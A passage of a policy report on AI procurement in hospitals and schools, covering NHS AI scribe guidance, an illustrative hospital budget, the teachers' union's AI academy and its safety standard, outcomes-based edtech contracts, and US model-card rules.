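In June 2026, the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for how they manage AI. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health network, announced the next month that it was the first to qualify. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the certificate does not cover individual products. A certified hospital can therefore still buy a sepsis model that does not work, although local checks should make that less likely.

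NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, now in its third version, is advisory but rests on binding rules. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that NHS organisations must complete a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan, whether or not the scribe is legally a medical device. Data protection law also applies. The guidance advises hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, train users, have clinicians approve every output, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pilots may last up to four months.

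NHS England's 2026 letter to trusts, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, tells boards to check that staff training, clear accountability and ongoing monitoring of benefits are in place. Boards cannot rely on the national list of AI scribe suppliers for this, because the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete.

| Requirement | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Joint Commission and CHAI (voluntary) | NHS England on AI scribes (guidance, partly based on binding rules) |
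|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of which practice will change | Partly: public bodies describe the process in which they will use a listed system | No | Partly: advises mapping current workflows |
| Named owner | Partly: named people oversee the system | Yes | Yes, for clinical safety |
| Paid staff time | No hours; "necessary support" for those who oversee the system | Training, but no paid time | Training, but no paid time |
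| Hidden local test | No | Partly: local checks, which need not be hidden | No |
| Measure of whether staff act on advice | Partly: logs could show it | No | Partly: monitoring of use |
| Comparison group | No | No | No |
| Date and threshold for stopping | Only for risk, not for lack of benefit | No | Pilots only, up to four months |

The rules are mostly about safety, so they cover oversight and training much better than whether the tool is worth having. A hospital could follow all three rules without finding out whether its AI scribes save any time.

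### A first-year budget

The table shows what the invented hospital would spend in its first year if it bought the scribes with the legal minimum and a short training session, and what it would spend if it met all seven requirements.

| First-year cost | Tool only | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, £600 per doctor | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Connecting the software to patient records | £40,000 | £40,000 |
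| Safety case, data protection assessment and audits of notes | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Training, 1 hour or 4 hours per doctor | £14,000 | £56,000 |
| One hour with a coach per doctor | – | £28,000 |
| Half-time project lead | – | £35,000 |
| Hidden test on 500 consultations | – | £7,000 |
| Analyst for the comparison group | – | £12,000 |
| Total | £199,000 | £323,000 |

Supplier invoices come to £160,000 under both plans. A finance director who looked only at those would miss a fifth of the cost of the cheaper plan and half the cost of the more expensive one.

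The return on the extra £124,000 depends on how much time the scribe saves and how often doctors use it. The 200 doctors hold 300,000 consultations a year, so saving one minute in each would free 5,000 hours, worth £350,000. The next table shows the value of the time saved minus the cost of the plan, assuming that doctors use the scribe in 40% of consultations without support and 70% with it.

| Minutes saved per consultation with a scribe | Tool only | With support |
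|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£59,000 | −£78,000 |
| 2 | +£81,000 | +£167,000 |
| 3 | +£221,000 | +£412,000 |

Support pays for itself if the scribe saves more than about 1.2 minutes per consultation. Below that, better support only gets doctors to use a low-value tool more. The whole plan, including support, breaks even at about 1.3 minutes.

NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking* (2026) suggests that scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, which would make support an excellent investment. In the randomised trial, scribes cut note-writing time by 9.5%, or about one minute per consultation for a doctor who spends two hours a day on notes and sees 12 patients. At that rate the hospital would lose money with either plan, and more with support. So it should try the scribes with perhaps 30 doctors and measure the time saved before it pays for 200 licences or trains anyone else.

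The result also depends heavily on how much support increases use. If support raised use only from 40% to 50%, it would not cover its cost even at three minutes per consultation. At two minutes, making half the doctors wait three months as a comparison group would cost about £46,000 after the saving on licences, cutting the advantage of support from £86,000 to £40,000.

Saving doctors' time does not in itself save the hospital money. If doctors use the time to see more patients, the hospital can count the extra patients. If they use it to go home on time, they may be less exhausted and more likely to stay, but the accounts will show £323,000 of spending and no return. Costs should fall in the second year, because the hospital will not have to connect the software or train most of its doctors again.

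### Poorer schools and hospitals

Requirements like these could stop the institutions that most need help from getting it. Dzramado and colleagues describe this as a paradox because staff shortages, poor internet connections and scattered data, which AI might ease, also prevent health services from adopting it.

The invented budget shows that the objection is serious. Five of its items would cost about the same at a much smaller hospital: the connection to patient records, the safety work, the project lead, the hidden test and the analyst. Together they cost £119,000. At a hospital with 20 doctors, the plan with support would cost nearly £7,000 per doctor, compared with about £1,600 at the hospital with 200.

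Ten small hospitals that shared those five costs equally would pay the same per doctor as the large one. But trusts in England's chest-imaging programme found sharing difficult because they used different computer systems and safety forms. One network avoided some duplicated work because it had already standardised its systems. Governments could therefore help poorer hospitals by paying for common systems and forms.

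National bodies can also take on some of the work. NHS England's guidance tells organisations that lack the skills for the safety documents to ask their regional health board for help, and NHS England promises in its letter to support implementation, starting in outpatient clinics. CHAI, the coalition behind the American guidance, wants hospitals of every size to interpret it flexibly, and its chief executive says hospitals should be able to use the guidance "no matter their resource level" (CHAI, 2025). Small rural hospitals can apply for the certificate too, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. But flexibility helps small hospitals mainly by letting them do less, and they may be the ones that most need to know whether a tool works on their own patients.

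Any buyer can afford some of the requirements. A poor school district can write down which practice will change, put someone in charge and set a stopping date without spending much. It can also give the software to half of its schools first, and may have to if it cannot afford it for all of them.

Penda met several of the expensive requirements in its low-cost clinics, but it had help from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation that most Kenyan clinics lack. If donors and governments want poorer institutions to use AI, they should pay for testing and staff time as well as software.

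A failed purchase also does more harm where money is short. The money Peru spent on laptops could have gone to something that helped pupils learn. A poor hospital can reasonably wait until others have tested a tool, provided they publish their results and the hospital checks the tool on some of its own patients before relying on it.

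## What AI providers should supply and be held to

A poor hospital that waits for others to test a tool may have to rely on the provider for the results. Providers also know things no single buyer can find out, such as how much help earlier customers needed and how many gave up. American school districts rarely make providers share what they know. Stanford University's SCALE Initiative analysed more than 120 contracts for services such as tutoring, curriculum and educational technology, and found that the vast majority did not define success for students or track outcomes.

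### What providers offer now

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have AI products for schools, and smaller companies make tools for planning lessons or tutoring. Hospitals can get AI as part of their electronic records systems, like Epic's sepsis models, or buy it separately, like the X-ray software in England.

Some providers supply people as well as software. Klein (2026) reports in *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* that one American district leader told researchers vendors usually train the staff and then "they kind of go away". But two companies whose pay depended partly on results each gave the district a dedicated contact person, who met with staff every week.

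AI companies also pay for teacher training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large union, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that the academy had a $23 million budget and would train more than 400,000 teachers. OpenAI pledged $10 million over five years, $2 million of it in kind, including engineering support and computing access.

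The academy's budget is about $58 per teacher, while coaching one teacher has cost $3,300 to $5,200. It can therefore offer short courses but not coaching, unless schools add their own money. Teachers do most of the training, with limited support from the developers, according to Education Week (2026). The academy's target is a number of teachers trained, so meeting it would not show that their pupils had learned more.

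AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) responds to critics of the funding and describes the partnership as "strategic necessity, not blind trust". The union's president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. She said they had been slower to sign the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

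Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promises safety and privacy protections to every school district in the United States from 1 November 2026. A district can have these protections written into its contract, and can then cancel or seek damages if the company breaks them. Microsoft signed the standard in September 2026, and Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that month that she hoped OpenAI would sign soon too. AFT (2026) announced an agreement with Anthropic in November.

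The National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard MOA* (2026), which Microsoft signed, has ten principles, mostly about data, safety and security. None requires a provider to show that pupils learn more. The provider's duties to help people use the product go no further than explanatory guides and webinars. The version Anthropic signed, the Academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), also excludes general-purpose products not primarily designed for education, even if schools use them.

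### What buyers could require

Before a sale, a provider should state in writing where its product has worked, who used it, how much they used it, and what help they had. Mindspark's provider, for example, would have to state that the gains came in schools with a full-time lab assistant, and that the trial did not test the lower level of support in recent versions.

Stating the evidence for a product costs a provider almost nothing if a good study already exists. Otherwise, the provider has to pay for one, which a new company may be unable to do. If a provider admits it has no evidence yet, a buyer can still deal with it by asking for a lower price or a small trial.

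Buyers also need data on who uses the product and how much. Mindspark's makers used such data to spot and reverse a fall in use, but the data help only if someone looks at them. *Outcomes Based Contracting for Education Technology* (Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, 2024), based on interviews with seven districts and eight providers, found that districts can generally track pupils' use, but not all of them regularly compared it with the intended amount.

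To learn whether pupils benefit, a district has to match these records with exam results, which the provider usually does not have. The academy's standard helps by letting districts export their data at any time, free, in common formats. It also protects pupils by banning keystroke logging, long-term profiling, and providers' use of pupils' data for research or product development. This leaves most of the evaluation to districts, many of which have no researchers.

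A provider should also help fit the product to each workplace and offer a way to test it there before launch. Penda's engineers did this with their alerts, and each hospital can tune Epic's second sepsis model.

Adapting a product to each site is expensive when every customer has different computer systems, as England's hospitals found with the chest-imaging software. It also weakens the provider's evidence, because a heavily customised product differs from the one in the published study. The provider could reasonably supply the settings and a hidden test mode, and the buyer could run the test, since the provider has an interest in the product passing.

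When a provider changes the AI model inside a product, earlier tests may no longer apply. The academy's standard requires providers to publish the product's known limitations and update them after substantial changes. Providers must also give notice before activating features that materially change how the AI operates, and let the school's administrator manage the settings. However, the notice can be an email or a website post, and the standard doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests.

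A buyer can repeat some of the tests itself. The invented English hospital could keep its 500 test consultations, if patients agreed, and run them through each new model. Reviewing all 500 would cost another £7,000 each time, while reviewing 100 would cost £1,400 but catch only a large decline. Providers can fairly object that keeping old models available costs money and that new ones are usually better. A buyer could accept that and still ask for a month's notice of a model change, with access to the new model during that month.

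The case for support after launch is less clear, because Penda was also improving its program around the time it began coaching. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting notes that many providers charge separately for licences and support, and recommends one price for both so that districts do not skip the support. A single price makes sense if the product depends on support, but a hospital whose doctors happily use their AI scribes without coaching would be paying for something it does not need. Providers' support also tends to concern the product, and a teacher may need help with teaching.

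Providers can also fail, as AllHere did in Los Angeles. The academy's standard gives customers at least 30 days to export their data after the agreement ends, but a bankrupt company may have no staff to run the export. A district is safer if it downloads its records every month. It can also pay in instalments for service already received. Los Angeles paid about half the price of its five-year contract for three months of service. Start-ups will object that they need money early, and a district that agrees to pay in advance takes on some of an investor's risk.

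Another protection is to place a copy of the software with a third party, which releases it if the provider closes. This works better for simple programs than for AI products, which need engineers, computing power and often another company's model to keep running.

### A contract that pays partly for results

Outcomes-based contracts attach money to some of these duties. The buyer pays part of the price in any case and the rest only if agreed results follow, usually for each pupil who reaches a target. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, a nonprofit that promotes the approach, has drafted model clauses for educational technology:

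- The provider delivers a set number of hours of training and support each month, and meets the district's leaders monthly to go through the data.
- The district makes sure that pupils use the product for a set number of minutes and sessions a week, and that a set share of teachers' training takes place with the teachers present.
- A provider that does not supply the support loses its payments for results.
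- A district that does not deliver the agreed use makes those payments for every pupil affected, whatever the results.

Suppose a district buys an AI mathematics tutor for 1,000 pupils. It pays a fixed $45 per pupil, plus $30 for each pupil who reaches a growth target on a standard test. The maximum price is $75,000, and 40% of that depends on results. This is the minimum share in the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Standards of Excellence High Dosage Tutoring*. The district promises that each pupil will use the tutor for 60 minutes a week. Without the tutor, 45% of the pupils would reach the target. If the tutor works, 55% of those who use it as agreed will reach the target. The figures for this district are invented.

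| Case | Pupils with the agreed use | Pupils who reach the target | Payments for results | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor works, full use | 1,000 | 550 | $16,500 | $61,500 |
| Tutor works, use falls short | 600 | 510 | $9,900, plus $12,000 for the other 400 pupils | $66,900 |
| Tutor does nothing, full use | 1,000 | 450 | $13,500 | $58,500 |

When use falls short, the district pays the provider $5,400 more, although 40 fewer pupils reach the target. This gives the district a reason to protect the hour a week, but it also benefits the provider, which gets $12,000 for the 400 pupils who missed out and would have expected $6,600 if they had used the tutor as agreed. Without the clause that makes it supply support, the provider would earn more if some schools never started.

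A more serious weakness is that the useless tutor costs only $3,000 less than the one that works, because most of the payment for results is for pupils who would have reached the target without a tutor.

The district could fix this by comparing its 1,000 pupils with 1,000 similar pupils who start a year later, and paying $300 for each additional pupil who reaches the target. The provider would then earn about $75,000 for a tutor that worked and about $45,000 for a useless one. However, luck would affect the payment more. Chance alone would typically move the result by about 22 pupils in either direction, worth about $6,700, and the variation would be larger still because pupils in the same school resemble each other. A large company with many contracts can absorb this variation better than a small one.

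### How the contracts have worked

The number of such contracts in American school districts grew from five in 2022 to 46 in 2025, according to K-12 Dive, a trade publication. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting values the 46 at $28 million, 42% of which depends on results. A new Michigan law requires schools to use this kind of contract to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

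Most of the early contracts were for tutoring by people. FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money* describes two of them. Duval County, Florida, paid the company FEV Tutor $800 for each eighth grader it taught, with further payments if the pupil met certain targets:

| Payment per pupil | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base fee | $800 |
| Reaching the midyear growth target | $530 |
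| Then reaching the end-of-year growth target | $700 |
| Also scoring proficient on the state test | $420 |

Of the 451 pupils FEV Tutor taught between January and May, 42% grew at least as much as the contract expected. Duval paid 57% of the possible performance fees and kept nearly $70,000. At the full rates above, the unpaid 43% would have been about $320,000, so lower rates or a cap probably applied to the half-year. The 42% figure has no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these pupils would have grown as much without a tutor.

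Ector County, Texas, tied much less of its payment to results. It paid $25 for each completed session, $27.50 or more if the pupil made more than a year's progress, and as little as $21.25 if the pupil fell back far enough. Even so, tracking each pupil's progress took up much of one manager's time towards the end of the year.

The Fresno school district in California signed a results-based contract for i-Ready, a reading and mathematics program, in 2024–25. Its procurement director told K-12 Dive that a committee from several departments met with the company weekly. The district did not pay the full price because it had not seen some of the expected results. She also said that using such contracts for everything would currently be very difficult.

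Digital Promise's *New Report* (2026) summarises a study of the first group of districts to buy software this way. Between 50% and 95% of the participating pupils used the products as much as the contracts required. Digital Promise, a nonprofit that worked on the study with the Center, calls this at least ten times the normal rate, which seems to come from comparing 50% with the 5% figure for Khan Academy. It also cites an estimate that more than 65% of licences go unused. Compared with the remaining 35%, the improvement would be less than threefold. These districts had also volunteered, chosen particular groups of pupils and agreed the required use with the provider, so the payment terms probably don't explain all of the difference.

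The best evidence on learning comes from Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), who studied eight early-adopting districts for the research organisation WestEd. They compared pupils who scored just below the cut-off for extra help with pupils who scored just above it, because the two groups are otherwise much alike.

They could do this for only four of ten programmes, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?* In the other six, schools had filled empty places with ineligible pupils, or eligible pupils had not turned up. Three of the four programmes improved results. The fourth, an online tutoring programme, lasted about two months when it should have run for most of the year.

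Among second graders who used the AI reading software in the study, the share reaching proficiency rose by 28 percentage points, but older pupils who used it gained nothing. A district that paid the same rate for every grade would have spent much of its money on pupils who did not benefit. A provider that knew this could include the difference in its statement of where the product works.

The study cannot show that the contracts caused any of these gains. The Center had also given each district about $80,000 of coaching and technical help, which alone might have led schools to monitor attendance and meet vendors more often. That is a modest cost for a million-dollar tutoring contract. But the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *Accountability in Action* reports that its first five software contracts averaged $100,000, so the same help would nearly double their cost. The Center is testing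 versions that cost less than $10,000 per district.

Total spending was about the same as under ordinary contracts. Some districts had to pay because they had not met their own obligations, and some vendors lost money.

Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb (2025), in *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting*, interviewed people from nine districts and seven tutoring companies. Many liked working more closely together, though one district leader compared setting the payment rates to rocket science. Districts said they relied heavily on outside help. Some companies worried about the financial risk, which Lu and colleagues think may be hardest on small ones. The sample came mostly from districts and companies that had joined the pilot, so it probably leans towards people who liked the idea.

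Providers may also concentrate on whoever is easiest to help, as the Stanford paper *How Outcomes Based Contracting Reshapes School District Vendor Relationships* points out. In its worked example, a pupil just below the growth target is worth $30 to the provider, while one far below it is probably worth nothing, even if that pupil learns more. Paying for each pupil's growth on a sliding scale, as Ector County did, reduces this problem.

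### Rules for suppliers in England and the United States

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards* for schools are aimed mainly at developers and suppliers. They cover subjects including filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. An update on 19 January 2026 added four standards, including ones on mental health and on manipulating users for commercial gain. Suppliers also have to build filtering into the product and state clearly what the product is for, according to the law firm Stone King's summary, *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*.

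The statement of purpose is a step towards telling schools where a product works, but a company can state its purpose precisely without evidence that the product achieves it.

Some suppliers assess themselves against the standards. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools for teachers, published a table showing how it meets each one. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards, and people who build such tools know which requirements are practical. Oak National Academy, a publicly funded maker of lesson materials, announced that its own AI tools exceed the standards (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*). Schools have no easy way to check these claims, and suppliers are unlikely to publish assessments that they fail, though both claims may be right.

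It is also still unclear what the standards mean in practice. In AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, the department and the University of Oxford have asked for imagined examples to illustrate them. Until schools and suppliers agree on what terms such as "cognitive development" mean, two companies with very different products could both honestly claim to comply.

In the United States, the main federal transparency rule for clinical AI applies to developers of certified health record software. ONC (2024), the federal office that coordinates health IT, revised its certification rules to cover "decision support interventions", which include software that predicts a patient's risk. Developers must tell hospitals how such a tool was developed, trained and validated, a disclosure often called a "model card". The requirement covers tools supplied as part of the certified software, as Covington's *HHS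 Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. An AI tool that a hospital buys separately can therefore fall outside it.

The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed dropping the model-card requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* sets out a proposal to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, partly to reduce costs for developers and health providers. The office still described this as a proposal in August 2026. If the office adopts it, the model-card requirement would end on the day the final rule is published, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their disclosures until then.

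One of the office's reasons is that model cards have not shown clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A doctor facing an alert is unlikely to stop and read one, but the people who most need the information are those who decide whether to buy the tool or switch it on. When Epic's first sepsis model came out, it would have helped them to know that the company had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis.

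A fairer test would be whether hospitals that read the cards choose better models or reject more bad ones. If the rule is removed, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, but a small rural hospital has less power to insist on it than a large chain.

### Who is responsible when a product goes unused?

Providers argue that much of what determines success is outside their control. One told WestEd's researchers that events in the district could affect its results and therefore its pay, which left it with "an outsized share of the risk". Klein gives the example of a trained teacher who leaves and whose replacement has to learn the product from the beginning. They have a point, since no outside company could have changed Kaiser's rosters or Rajasthan's timetables.

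Critics answer that low use is predictable. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* cites an estimate that 65% of licences go unused and argues that federal money for AI in education should pay first for the capacity to put it into practice. The 65% figure is weaker than it sounds, since Digital Promise traces it partly to a 2018 report, from before schools had chatbots. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting attributes low use to competing demands on schools, districts that do not monitor use, and too little support from providers.

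Each party should be responsible for what it controls and what it knows. A provider cannot free an hour in the timetable, so a district that promised the hour should pay if it does not deliver it. If the provider carried all the risk, districts would have less reason to keep their promises. But a provider can see how much all its customers use the product. If only one pupil in 20 reaches the recommended use, the provider can foresee that use will probably be low in the next district too, while the district may have no idea.

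A provider that sells its product on the results of the one pupil in 20 who reaches the recommended use, without mentioning the other 19, wastes public money, and could have predicted as much. It should have to disclose the share of pupils who reach that level of use in ordinary schools, and the average effect across all pupils if it has measured one. This would take little extra work, because companies that report results for heavy users already have the data. Providers could also publish the share for schools that gave the product enough time, so that a good product doesn't look bad when the fault lies with schools, and buyers can see what they have to do.

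Even if providers disclose more, buyers will still be reading figures that providers produced about themselves. Epic's figures were right for its second sepsis model, but at many hospitals they were wrong for its first. OpenAI also paid for the more encouraging of the two Penda studies. Organisations that promote a remedy have a similar conflict of interest. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting commissioned WestEd's evaluation, although the published findings include much that is unflattering to its approach.

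Under the academy's standard, Microsoft has agreed to pay within 12 months for a peer-reviewed study of how well AI products in schools work for different groups of pupils and how accessible they are. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods and publication, and Microsoft cannot delay or edit the results. School districts cannot enforce this promise; only the academy and the union can. The standard does not require a study of whether pupils learn more, but the same terms would suit one.

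Weingarten told Education Week (2026) that she wants the standard to become the industry norm and that the union will keep pressing governments to put protections into law. A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and companies with the weakest evidence have the least reason to agree to a study they cannot control.
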